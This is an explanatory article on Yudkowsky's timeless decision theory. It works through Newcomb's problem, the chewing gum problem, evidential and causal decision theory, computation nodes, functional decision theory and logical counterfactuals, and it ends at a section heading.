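# Timeless decision theory: a choice as evidence about one's own computation, and the objection from genes

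## Newcomb's problem, the chewing gum problem, and two ways to evaluate a choice

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed timeless decision theory (TDT) in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) as a theory of how an agent with given beliefs and goals ought to choose. Decision theorists have disagreed for more than fifty years about choices that are evidence of something they do not cause. For example, a person's decision can reveal what a good predictor foresaw, or which gene the person carries, without changing the prediction or the gene. Someone who follows TDT counts a choice as evidence about anything that runs or predicts the calculation behind it, but not about genes or other physical causes of the choice. Critics find that restriction arbitrary, because a gene that shapes a decision is correlated with the decision just as a prediction is.

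Yudkowsky offered timeless decision theory (TDT) as a replacement for two older theories. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had performed. Under causal decision theory (CDT), you should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. In ordinary life the two rules nearly always lead to the same choice, since an act is usually good news because it does some good. They lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem and the chewing gum problem. Many people like EDT's answer to the first and CDT's answer to the second, so neither theory gives them both answers.

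### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem. The Harvard philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published the first paper on it in 1969.

You face two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a being called the Predictor studied you and forecast your choice. If it expected you to take only box B, it put the million there. If it expected you to take both, it left box B empty. Nothing you do now can change what is in the box. Suppose you also know that the Predictor has been right about 99% of the people who took one box and 99% of the people who took both.

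| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT asks how much money to expect on learning that you had made each choice. For simplicity, let every dollar be worth the same to you. Then

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

and one-boxing wins by a mile. The Predictor does not even have to be very good. In 1974 Nozick reviewed readers' letters about the puzzle as a guest in Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column, and he reported in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* that many of them had worked out the break-even point. It is an accuracy of 50.05%, a hair better than tossing a coin.

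A follower of CDT does the sum differently. Let *p* be your probability that box B is full. Your choice comes too late to affect the contents, so *p* has to be the same number whichever act you are evaluating:

one box: *p* × $1,000,000

both boxes: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of *p*. Decision theorists say it "dominates" one-boxing, meaning it does better in each possible state of the world. Under the dominance principle, you should take a dominant act when your choice cannot affect which state is actual.

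If someone is certain of taking both boxes, CDT and EDT disagree only about what one-boxing would have been worth. That person should think there is a 1% chance that box B is full. With *p* = 0.01 in the CDT sum, two-boxing is worth $11,000, the same as under EDT. One-boxing would have been worth $990,000 under EDT, but $10,000 under CDT, where *p* stays at 0.01.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an argument for taking both boxes. Suppose a friend helped to fill the boxes and wants you to have as much money as possible. Whether box B is full or empty, she will advise you to take both, because you get the extra thousand either way. You already know what she would tell you, and it would be odd to act against the advice of a well-wisher who knows everything relevant.

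One-boxers argue that two-boxing does not maximize money, since nearly everyone who took one box left with a million dollars and nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) that if a being is good at predicting irrational behavior and pays well for it, irrational people will get rich. Schwarz's textbook compares one-boxers to passengers in business class, who are richer on average than those in economy, though nobody gets rich by buying the ticket. On this view, the one-boxers had better options than the two-boxers, and they passed up a free thousand dollars.

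The argument has not produced agreement. Of the first 148 letters that readers sent to *Scientific American*, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both (the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up). Professional philosophers lean slightly toward taking both boxes. In a 2020 survey that the encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* cites, 39.0% took both and 31.2% took one.

### The chewing gum problem

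People who follow EDT can get the million in Newcomb's problem, but Yudkowsky also presents a case in which EDT looks much worse. Suppose a medical study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, compared with 10% of people who don't. That seems like a good reason to give up gum. Then a second study finds a gene, CGTA, and reports death rates separately for people with and without it.

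| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewers do better in both rows because saliva from chewing kills the bacteria that form the abscesses, as laboratory work has shown. Chewers die more often overall because the gene both makes people prone to abscesses and inclines them to chew. Natural selection may have given carriers this habit because it partly protects them. The chewing gum problem is whether to chew, given these facts.

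To apply the two theories to this case, we need to know how closely gum-chewing tracks the gene. We can't work this out from the first study, because no mixture of the table's rows can produce its figures. Its 90% death rate for chewers is higher than the table's rate for chewers who have the gene, and its 10% rate for non-chewers is lower than the table's rate for non-chewers who lack it. The error is harmless, and we can instead assume that 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers carry the gene. We also assume that half of all people chew, so half of the whole population carries the gene.

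A follower of EDT takes the news about the gene into account. The chance of dying, given each act, is

chew: 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9%

avoid: 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11% = 19.8%

so this agent avoids gum. A follower of CDT reasons that chewing does not give anybody a gene, and keeps the probability of carrying it at one half throughout:

chew: 0.5 × 89% + 0.5 × 8% = 48.5%

avoid: 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 11% = 55%

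This agent chews, and it would still chew if its probability of having the gene were not one half. If that probability is *g*, chewing cuts the agent's risk by 3 + 7*g* percentage points, which is always between 3 and 10.

In the chewing gum problem, most people side with CDT. A friend who heard that you had taken up gum might well be alarmed about your genes, but refusing it would only make the news about them better while depriving you of real protection. David Lewis charged EDT with commending an irrational policy of "managing the news". Robert Stalnaker had made the same complaint in a 1972 letter to Lewis, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (1980). If an act is evidence of a good state of affairs but does nothing to bring it about, "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform the act.

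In what philosophers call medical Newcomb problems, a gene or lesion causes both a harmless act and a bad outcome, so the act is evidence of the outcome but does not cause it. The best known is the smoking lesion, in which a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer, an explanation that tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s. In Gibbard and Harper's version, King Solomon wonders whether to send for another man's wife. Kings who lack charisma tend to do such things and also tend to lose their thrones, but people revolt because of these kings' sneaky bearing, not because they send for other men's wives. Yudkowsky preferred an example about chewing gum because smoking does cause cancer, and readers who know this have trouble reasoning as if it did not.

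Some defenders of EDT deny that it has this bad consequence. They argue that a smoker who already feels the craving learns nothing more about the gene from smoking (the "tickle defense"). The calculation above assumes that you have no such evidence from your own cravings.

### Conditioning and intervening

Both theories tell an agent to maximize expected utility, which is an average of how much the agent values each possible outcome, weighted by how probable the outcome is. They differ in the probability that goes into the average. With *u*(*x*) for the value of outcome *x*, and the sum running over all the outcomes, the expected utility of an act *a* is

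EDT: EU(*a*) = Σ *u*(*x*) · P(*x* | *a*)

CDT: EU(*a*) = Σ *u*(*x*) · P(*x* | do(*a*))

P(*x* | *a*) is the ordinary conditional probability, the probability you would give *x* after learning that *a* had happened. P(*x* | do(*a*)) is the probability of *x* if somebody intervened to make *a* happen. Stalnaker's letter already contained a version of the causal formula that used the probability of the statement "if I were to do *a*, *x* would happen" instead of the do-expression. Gibbard and Harper developed this version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes several more formulations, which lead to the same recommendations wherever their background assumptions hold. Yudkowsky uses the version with "do", which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, because TDT is a modification of Pearl's causal diagrams.

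A causal diagram is a set of variables with arrows running from causes to their direct effects, and the arrows never form a loop. Each variable has a table giving its probabilities for every setting of its direct causes. In Pearl's example, as Yudkowsky retells it, the season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, the rain and the sprinkler affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and the wetness affects whether the sidewalk is slippery.

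Now suppose you look out of the window and see that the sidewalk is wet. You should think it more likely that it has rained, and you should revise your opinion about the sprinkler and the season too. Revising all your probabilities when you learn a variable's value is called conditioning. Suppose instead that you empty a bucket of water on the sidewalk. The wet sidewalk now tells you nothing about the rain, because you made it wet. Setting a variable yourself is called intervening. In the diagram, you erase the arrows that lead into "wet", write in the value you chose, leave everything else as it was, and recalculate. The probability that the sidewalk is slippery still changes, because slipperiness depends on wetness, but the probabilities for the season stay the same.

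The gum diagram has three variables and three arrows. One arrow runs from the gene to chewing, one from the gene to the abscess, and one, the protective effect, from chewing to the abscess. So the probability of any full combination is

P(gene) × P(chewing | gene) × P(abscess | gene, chewing)

If we condition on chewing, the chance of an abscess is

P(abscess | chew) = Σ P(*g* | chew) · P(abscess | *g*, chew)

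where *g* runs over "gene present" and "gene absent". If we intervene, we erase the arrow from the gene to chewing, and the middle factor of the product goes with it. What remains is

P(abscess | do(chew)) = Σ P(*g*) · P(abscess | *g*, chew)

The two expressions differ only in the probability they use for the gene. Conditioning uses its probability among chewers, which is 0.9, and intervening uses its probability in the population, which is 0.5. This accounts for the entire gap between 80.9% and 48.5%. Both sums use the same death rates from the table, so the two theories agree about the medical facts.

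EDT and CDT would also recommend the same choice if you could take a genetic test. A carrier who knows the result compares 89% with 99% and chews, and a non-carrier compares 8% with 11% and also chews. Knowing whether you have the gene screens off the bad news, because chewing then carries no further information about the gene and only the protective effect remains. Yudkowsky gives a purer example, in which a gene makes people fond of grapes and also makes them burst into flames. Grape-eaters combust more often than other people in the population at large, but once you know whether someone has the gene, their eating grapes gives no further evidence about whether they will combust.

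Knowledge has the same effect in Newcomb's problem. Someone who can see into box B compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, or $1,000 with nothing, and takes both boxes under either theory. This has a strange consequence for followers of EDT, which Schwarz's textbook presents as an exercise. His Predictor is a demon who threatens to reveal what is in the box unless you pay £100,000. A follower of EDT should pay, because an agent who looks will take both boxes, and the demon has most likely foreseen this and left the box empty.

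### Nozick's question

In the standard causal diagram of Newcomb's problem, your state of mind affects both your choice and an outcome you care about, as the gene does in the chewing gum problem. At seven in the morning, the Predictor observes your state of mind and either fills box B or leaves it empty. At eight, that same state of mind leads to your choice. If you intervene on your choice, you cut it off from your state of mind at seven, and the probability that the box is full doesn't change. If you condition on your choice, you learn about your state of mind and, through it, about the box.

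Many people find it natural to take one box and chew the gum, but neither formula yields both choices. An agent who always conditions takes one box and gives up gum, while an agent who always intervenes takes both boxes and chews. One-boxers' favorite argument is that they end up rich, but the same reasoning also favors avoiding gum. On the numbers above, people who avoid gum survive about four times as often as people who chew it, yet few would take that as a reason to stop chewing.

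In 1969 Nozick, who favored two-boxing, asked one-boxers what difference between Newcomb's problem and his parallel cases could justify refusing the dominant act in the first and taking it in the others. One of those cases, which he retold in Gardner's column, has the same form as the chewing gum problem. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also gives people a bent for scholarship. The son would enjoy life as an academic somewhat more than life as a baseball player, whether or not he has the disease. He chooses baseball, because an academic career would be a sign that the sick man was his father. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild". The man's choice of career cannot alter his paternity, which was settled long ago, but the contents of box B were also settled before you chose.

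Nozick did not think that the question settled the matter. You cannot decide a hard case merely by producing an easy one that resembles it and asking your opponent to find the difference. Whatever makes one case easy and the other hard might itself be a reason to decide them differently. So a two-boxer who relies on the parallel must explain why Newcomb's problem feels less clear, without citing a difference that would justify one-boxing.

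In 1993 Nozick suggested that people give some weight to both kinds of expected utility, which could explain the popular pair of answers. On the numbers used here, the evidential sum in Newcomb's problem favors taking one box by $979,000, and the causal sum favors taking both by $1,000. A person will therefore take one box if the evidential sum gets barely more than 0.1% of the weight. In the gum case, the evidential sum favors not chewing by 61.1 percentage points, and the causal sum favors chewing by 6.5, so a person will chew unless the evidential weight reaches nearly 10%. Anyone whose evidential weight falls between those two thresholds will take one box and chew the gum. If people do think this way, they answer the two problems differently because the evidential difference is much larger relative to the causal one in Newcomb's problem.

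Most two-boxers say there is no difference between Newcomb's problem and the chewing gum problem. Gibbard and Harper remark in passing that Newcomb's problem "has the same structure as the case of Solomon". If they are right, anyone who takes only one box must, to be consistent, also give up gum. Giving up gum is foolish, so one-boxing is foolish too. Yudkowsky denies that the problems share a structure. He holds that the Predictor's forecast depends on the output of the calculation you use to decide, but that your genes do not.

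## How timeless decision theory represents a decision as the output of a computation

Yudkowsky argues that the standard causal diagram of Newcomb's problem lacks a variable that even an onlooker would need in order to predict what happens. He extends Pearl's diagrams with a variable for the unknown result of a calculation, which is useful even when nobody has a decision to make. He then treats an agent's own decision as a result of this kind.

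### Two calculators

Suppose you program two calculators to multiply 678 by 987. You inspect both, transistor by transistor, until you're satisfied that each will multiply correctly. Then you send one to Mongolia and the other to Neptune, and set both to display their answers at five o'clock on Tuesday, so that no signal can pass between them in time. You don't work out the product yourself, but someone you trust tells you that it is either 669,186 or 669,168, so you give each number a probability of 50%.

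The probability that both screens will show 669,186 is also 50%, because they will show the same number. But a standard causal diagram can't give this answer. By a rule called the Markov condition, if two variables in such a diagram are correlated only through a common cause, full knowledge of that cause screens off one from the other, as the gene did in the grape example.

The rule works well for dice. Suppose I roll a die, seal copies of the result in two envelopes, and send one to Mongolia and one to Neptune. A helper in each place rolls another die and adds the result to the number in the envelope. If the total in Mongolia is 10, the number in the envelopes must be at least 4, so the total on Neptune must be at least 5. But if you already saw my roll, learning the total in Mongolia gives you no more information about the total on Neptune.

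The calculators also have a common cause, the factory that built them. You have already inspected everything about the machines that the factory could have affected, so the factory can no longer explain any correlation between the displays. On a diagram with no other common cause, the two displays are independent, so the probability that both show 669,186 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

| | Factory as the only common cause | Correct probability |
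|---|---|---|
| Both show 669,186 | 25% | 50% |
| Both show 669,168 | 25% | 50% |
| The screens disagree | 50% | 0% |

Anyone who bet using the figures in the middle column would lose money. A ticket that pays $100 if Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 is worth nothing, but by those figures it would be worth $25. A ticket that pays $2.10 if Mongolia shows 669,186 *or* Neptune shows 669,168 always pays, so it is worth buying for $2, but by those figures it would be worth only about $1.58.

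Here you know enough about the machines and all the inputs to the calculation, but you don't know its output. This condition is known as logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky represents it by adding a variable for the product, which we can call a computation node, with an arrow to each screen. If you see 669,186 on the screen in Mongolia, you can infer the product, and from it what the screen on Neptune will show.

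A computation node behaves like any other hidden cause. Yudkowsky's 2009 blog post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, which preceded the long paper, gives the example of three slightly unreliable calculators multiplying 123 by 456. Two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. You would conclude that the product is probably 56,088 and that the third calculator made a mistake, just as you would weigh the reports of three witnesses to an event you had not seen.

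Yudkowsky argues that people who have to act need a probability for a product they haven't calculated, though some statisticians would object that a product is a fixed number, so giving it a probability makes no sense. For example, suppose someone must choose between being shot if the product is 669,186 and being shot unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. A sensible person who hasn't done the multiplication picks the first, because it carries a 50% risk instead of about 94%. Yudkowsky does not say how to find such probabilities in general, and suggests asking a human mathematician for now.

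For Yudkowsky, a computation node represents someone's ignorance of a computation's output. He does not believe that an abstract number makes a calculator's screen light up. The node is useful because this ignorance follows the same rules as ignorance of a physical cause. A being that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would not need computation nodes.

A computation, in this sense, is a fully specified calculation. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm, and two calculators that run it on different numbers may give different outputs. "Multiply 678 by 987" is a computation, and it has the same output wherever anyone runs it correctly.

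### Andy and his copy

A computation node matters when the same computation runs in more than one place. Nobody can run a human brain twice from the same starting point, so Yudkowsky asks us to imagine Andy, whose mind runs on a computer. If you restart Andy from the same state and give him the same experiences, he will do the same thing again.

Andy is going to face Newcomb's problem. At seven in the morning, the experimenters copy him and his surroundings. They play the copy a recording saying that box B has already been filled or left empty, then ask it to choose. If the copy takes only box B, they put a million dollars in the real Andy's box B. If it takes both boxes, they leave his box B empty. At eight, the real Andy hears the same recording and chooses. By then, he has no way to affect whether the money is there.

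An onlooker who has examined Andy completely at seven but has not worked out what he will do is in the same position as the person with the two calculators. She doesn't know what Andy or the copy will choose, but she knows that they will choose alike. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that Andy will take one box. If she used a diagram in which Andy's state at seven was the only common cause, she would have to treat the choices as independent and put the chance that they differ at 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%. To get the right answer, zero, she needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with one arrow to Andy's choice and another to the copy's. A third arrow runs from the copy's choice to box B. She can then conclude that the box has a 60% chance of being full.

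Yudkowsky holds that Andy should use the same diagram for himself. Andy then has two possibilities to compare:

- If his computation outputs "one box", the copy took one box, box B is full, and Andy leaves with $1,000,000.
- If his computation outputs "both boxes", the copy took both, box B is empty, and Andy leaves with $1,000.

Andy prefers $1,000,000 to $1,000, so he takes one box. He could get the other two payoffs in Newcomb's problem, $1,001,000 and $0, only if he and his copy chose differently.

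Yudkowsky describes Bob, a causal decision theorist who has watched a thousand games and easily predicts that the next person to take only one box will find a million dollars in it. When his own turn comes, Bob expects to take both boxes, infers that box B is empty, and concludes that he would get nothing if he took it alone. To reach this conclusion, he has to imagine a single computation giving one output in him and another in the Predictor's simulation. Yudkowsky compares this to imagining that 678 × 987 equals 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune.

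Yudkowsky has Bob reply that he would get nothing if some outside force, unknown to the Predictor, pressed the one-box button for him. Bob thinks this is the right way to imagine taking one box, because it isolates what the act itself would cause. Andy's diagram doesn't refute him. He could accept all of it, use it to predict what everyone will do, and still evaluate his options by intervening on his physical choice at eight o'clock. That would cut the arrow from the computation node to his choice and leave the probability that the box is full unchanged. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that one can use timeless diagrams without following timeless decision theory. To get one-boxing, we also need a rule about where in the diagram to intervene.

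### The decision rule

The rule of TDT is to consider each possible output of your decision computation, work out the expected utility if the computation has that output, and return the best one. Yudkowsky adds that this is "the very same computation that is currently executing", the one that is doing the evaluating. In the notation used above for EDT and CDT, with *C* for the output of the agent's computation, the rule is to maximize

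TDT: EU(*a*) = Σ *u*(*x*) · P(*x* | *C* = *a*)

This looks like the formula for EDT, except that the agent supposes that a computation had a certain output, rather than that a body made a certain movement. The difference matters even when there is no Predictor. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions, and will take the better one only if cosmic rays strike its hardware. If the agent follows EDT, it would treat taking the better action as evidence that its hardware was damaged, and might avoid the action for that reason. But cosmic rays can't change the output of a calculation, so if the agent supposes instead that its computation outputs the better action, it has no reason to think that anything struck it.

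The 2010 paper states the rule in words but never gives the formal algorithm. Yudkowsky writes that he will delay the algorithm because he first wants to add some steps related to Richard Jeffrey's idea of ratifiability, under which you should choose an act only if it still looks best assuming you have decided on it.

*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* does contain a formula. It tells the agent to choose the action *A* that maximizes

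Σ Utility(*O*) · P(this computation yields *A* □→ *O* | rest of universe)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *O*. The box and arrow stand for "if this were so, that would be so", and Yudkowsky specifies that the agent should evaluate this by surgery on the diagram, in other words by intervening. In plain English, his advice is to "choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement".

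For a version that someone could carry out step by step, we can turn to Alex Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2013). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published both papers, called Altair's the more precise of the two. An agent that follows Altair's procedure starts with an ordinary causal diagram of its situation and does the following:

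1. It finds the variables that are results of calculations, and sorts them into groups so that all the members of a group come from the same calculation.
2. For each group, it adds a node for the result of that calculation, with an arrow to every member.
3. It picks out the node that stands for the result of its own decision process, and treats this as the decision node.
4. It cuts any arrows that lead into the decision node, sets the node to each possible action in turn, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

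In Andy's case, the agent would group Andy's choice with the copy's and, in the last step, compare $1,000,000 with $1,000.

Altair's own example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If we use the numbers that Altair suggests as a mnemonic, your payoffs are

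| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| You defect | 4 | 2 |

You aren't sure how the other player decides. Let *q* be the probability that she runs the same computation as you, and suppose that otherwise she cooperates with probability *c*, whatever your computation outputs. If your computation outputs "cooperate", then with probability *q* she cooperates too, and similarly for "defect". The expected payoffs are

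cooperate: 3*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 + 2*c*)

defect: 2*q* + (1 − *q*)(2 + 2*c*)

The expected payoff from cooperating exceeds that from defecting by 2*q* − 1. So with these payoffs, a follower of TDT cooperates if the other player is more likely than not to be running the same computation, whatever the value of *c*. Against someone who cooperates no matter what, *q* is zero and the follower of TDT defects. A follower of CDT defects at every value of *q*, even against an exact copy, because an intervention on one player's act does not change the other's act.

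Altair admits that the first two steps are not yet an algorithm. Nobody has a general method for recognizing that two physical events are results of the same calculation, or for assigning probabilities to a result that hasn't been worked out. People use their judgment for both when they draw the diagram.

### Evidential or causal?

TDT has been described in both evidential and causal terms. In his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky uses the language of EDT when he writes of expected utility "conditional upon" an output. He also says that TDT counts as a causal theory if that means a theory that uses inherently causal language. Altair calls the nodes TDT adds an addendum to CDT.

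Both descriptions fit Andy's case because his computation node has no parents, meaning that no arrows lead into it. Take Andy's state at seven as known, and write *c* for the output of his computation, *s* for the copy's choice, *b* for the contents of the box, and *d* for what Andy does at eight. The probability of any full combination is

P(*c*) × P(*s* | *c*) × P(*b* | *s*) × P(*d* | *c*)

To condition on the output "one box", we keep the combinations in which *c* is "one box" and divide by P(one box), so that the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The division cancels the first factor. To intervene, we erase the arrows into the computation node, of which there are none, and replace the first factor with certainty. Either way we are left with

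P(*s* | one box) × P(*b* | *s*) × P(*d* | one box)

and Andy expects the same million dollars. Conditioning and intervening gave different answers in the chewing gum problem because an arrow led from the gene to chewing.

Pearl had used the same fact to turn interventions into ordinary conditioning. In an alternative kind of diagram, which Yudkowsky borrows, Pearl gives a variable an extra parent that works like a switch. When the switch is idle, the variable responds to its usual causes. At any other setting, the switch fixes the variable's value and the usual causes have no effect. The switch has no parents, so you can condition on its position to find out what would happen if you set the variable by hand.

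A node without parents does not have to stand for something uncaused. In Pearl's sidewalk diagram, no arrow leads into "season", though we know perfectly well that the tilt of the Earth causes the seasons. We can leave the tilt out because it affects the slipperiness of the sidewalk only by way of the season. Human decisions often fail this test. Doctors who run clinical trials let a coin decide which patients get the drug, because their own choices might depend on how ill each patient looked. If something affected both an agent's computation and an outcome the agent cared about, and did so by separate routes, we could not draw the computation node without parents, and conditioning and intervening could give different answers. (Whether the gum gene does this is a matter for the next section.)

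The two descriptions also differ if the agent is certain what its output will be. Conditioning on an event means dividing by its probability, so the agent can't condition on an output it gives zero probability, though it can still intervene to set that output.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009) discusses an example from the philosopher Gary Drescher in which an agent reaches a false conclusion by conditioning on its own choice. The agent can choose among several actions, including *A*7, worth 7, and *A*6, worth 6. It knows that it always picks the most valuable action. It considers *A*6 and reasons, "Suppose I choose *A*6. I always choose the best, and *A*7 is worth 7, so *A*6 must be worth at least 7." The conclusion follows from the premises, but *A*6 is worth 6. The agent has treated its hypothetical choice as evidence about the values it uses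 to calculate that choice. Yudkowsky blocks the inference by cutting the output off from the starting conditions of the computation. The agent may then ask what would follow from an output of *A*6, but it may not infer anything about what led to it.

This example favors the causal description. In Andy's case, an agent that intervenes on its output gets the same answer as one that conditions on it, and in Drescher's case, the agent that intervenes gets a sensible answer. But "causal" describes only the form of the calculation. The arrow from the product of two numbers to a calculator screen is not a physical process, so a decision theorist who requires causes to be physical events will not accept TDT as a version of CDT.

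### The formula of functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, settled on intervention. They present functional decision theory (FDT) as a new theory, and count TDT among several earlier proposals that resemble it. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is

FDT: EU(*a*) = Σ *u*(*x*) · P(*x* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*) = *a*))

Here *P* is the agent's probability distribution and *G* is a diagram of what depends on what, including what depends on the results of calculations. FDT(*P*, *G*) is the variable in that diagram for the output of the agent's decision procedure when it starts from *P* and *G*. Where FDT intervenes on this variable, the CDT formula has do(*a*), which intervenes on how the agent's body moves.

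Yudkowsky and Soares apply the formula to a Predictor who is right 99% of the time. Their agent, Fiona, uses a diagram with arrows from her decision function to both her act and the prediction. The probability that box B is full is 0.99 when she sets the function's output to "one box" and 0.01 when she sets it to "both boxes". The expected values of the two options are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as under EDT.

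The resemblance to EDT ends if the agents become certain of what they will do. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe Eve, who follows EDT. If Eve is certain that she will take both boxes, she gives the alternative probability zero, so she cannot evaluate it and takes both. Fiona can still compare the two interventions even when she is certain of her output.

Fiona's procedure can, without circularity, consult a diagram that contains a variable for the procedure's own output, because she can name that output before she knows what it is. Similarly, you can write down "678 × 987" and reason about it without knowing the product. The mathematician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can contain and manipulate an accurate description of itself.

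FDT also differs from CDT in how an agent responds to an observation. A follower of CDT revises her probabilities and then intervenes on her act. Fiona, who follows FDT, intervenes on a different variable, the output of her decision function *given that observation*. Suppose box B is transparent and Fiona can see the million dollars in it. Followers of EDT and CDT would both take the extra thousand. Fiona leaves it, because the Predictor filled the box after forecasting what her function would output if she saw the box full.

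### Supposing that a calculation came out differently

When Andy considers taking both boxes, he supposes that his computation outputs "both boxes". But the computation has only one output, "one box", so his supposition could not have been true, just as 678 × 987 could not have equaled 669,168. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise a counterpossible, and they don't agree on what makes one true.

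Ordinary logic can't tell us what would be true if a calculation had a different result, because anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that 678 × 987 is 669,168. Since it is also 669,186, the two numbers are equal, and subtracting one from the other gives 18 = 0. Dividing by 18 gives 1 = 0, which implies that a box with a million dollars in it has no dollars in it. To suppose a false result without reaching such conclusions, we must also give up some other truths of arithmetic, and we need a rule for choosing which ones.

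Yudkowsky concedes that a timeless agent imagines impossible worlds, one for every option it ends up rejecting, but he argues that the agent doesn't yet know which worlds are impossible. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians could reason about what would follow if it were false. Bob, by contrast, pictures one computation with two different outputs and can see the contradiction as he does so. The difference is real but shrinks as agents get better at predicting themselves. Yudkowsky says that the agent doesn't know its decision as a logical fact so long as it admits the tiniest possibility that further thought will change its answer, but an agent that had proved what it would output could no longer admit that possibility.

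The question "What if my decision function had a different output?" supposes something impossible. The agent could instead ask "What if I used a different decision function?", which does not, but Yudkowsky and Soares reject this alternative because the Predictor in Newcomb's problem has made a forecast about the function the agent actually uses. To get the right answer, the agent would also have to imagine that everyone who had studied its actual function predicted it as though it behaved like the other one. The agent would then again be asking how things would stand if a fixed function behaved differently.

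In a variant of Newcomb's problem that Martin Gardner proposed in 1974, box B is transparent and contains a slip of paper with a large number on it. You can't tell whether the number is prime, but you get a million dollars if it is. The Predictor chose a prime if it expected you to take only box B, and a composite number otherwise. Gardner observed that you can't turn a composite number into a prime by an act of will. Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that you can't change your own decision either, since you will only make one. He proposes that decision theorists say a decision *determines* outcomes rather than *changes* them.

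Yudkowsky's change of vocabulary resolves the complaint about willpower, but it leaves unclear what we should imagine. Suppose that the number on the slip is prime and that you are going to take only box B. If you had taken both boxes, the Predictor might have written a different number or made a mistake. Or this same number might have been composite, in which case supposing a different output for your computation also changes a separate piece of arithmetic. Supposing a different output doesn't determine which of these would have happened.

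Decision theorists who work on the problem acknowledge that they lack a solution. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) is a related proposal in which an agent chooses a policy that specifies what it would do for each thing it might observe. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) relies on a "mathematical intuition module", a part of the agent that somehow judges how likely one output makes another. Soares and Fallenstein call the missing piece a theory of logical counterfactuals, and wrote in 2014 that no fully satisfactory one existed. They did not know how to encode logical relations in a diagram, or how a change at one node should affect the others.

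Three years later, Yudkowsky and Soares had not filled the gap. They first wrote FDT with an operator called "true", which would take any statement of logic or mathematics and return the agent's probabilities supposing it was true. They could not define this operator, so they replaced it with "do" and required someone to supply the diagram *G*. They call working out such diagrams from observation "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT, and are not sure that it can be done satisfactorily with Pearl's methods. In a footnote they mention that some of their colleagues hope for an evidential version, in which the agent would condition on its output, but nobody had defined conditional probabilities for false statements of logic.

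Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because people cope with it. We can often tell when someone is predicting us, and we can think about how their prediction would differ if we were going to act otherwise. That is fair in Andy's case, because the story stipulates that he and his copy run the same computation, so everyone will draw the same arrows. But when people disagree about whether something depends on a computation's output, they can't settle it by applying the formula, because whoever drew the diagram *G* has already answered the question.

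## Why the gene drops out of the calculation

In section 11.1 of his 2010 paper, Yudkowsky draws a timeless diagram for the chewing gum problem. In this diagram, the gene affects whether a person gets an abscess and which computation the person uses to decide about gum, but it doesn't affect the output of any computation. A follower of TDT who accepts this diagram will chew, even if everybody who chews has the gene.

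### A correlation that readers can destroy

The people in the gum studies did not know about the gene. They chewed if they felt like it, and the gene affected what they felt like doing. Yudkowsky notes that the correlation may not hold among people who have read the studies and can reason about them. If these readers all follow CDT, they all chew, with or without the gene, so chewing is no longer evidence about whether a reader has it. If half the population has the gene, half of these readers have it too, and 48.5% of all the readers die of abscesses.

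The correlation also disappears if every reader follows EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in a population of evidential reasoners who know about the smoking lesion, nobody smokes, so smoking and cancer are not correlated. In the gum case, all the readers would avoid gum and 55% of them would die. They would give up real protection because of a correlation that held only among people who hadn't read the studies.

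This is awkward for anyone who uses the gum case against EDT. The evidential calculation against chewing gum used an 80.9% death rate among chewers. If that figure doesn't apply to people who have read the studies and thought about them, EDT doesn't require them to use it. The problem remains only if the gene affects the conclusions of informed people. *Did EDT get it right all along?* discusses whether the cause in such a story changes people's decision theory, their utility function or their information. In Yudkowsky's version, the gene changes the whole computation.

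### Louie and the two computations

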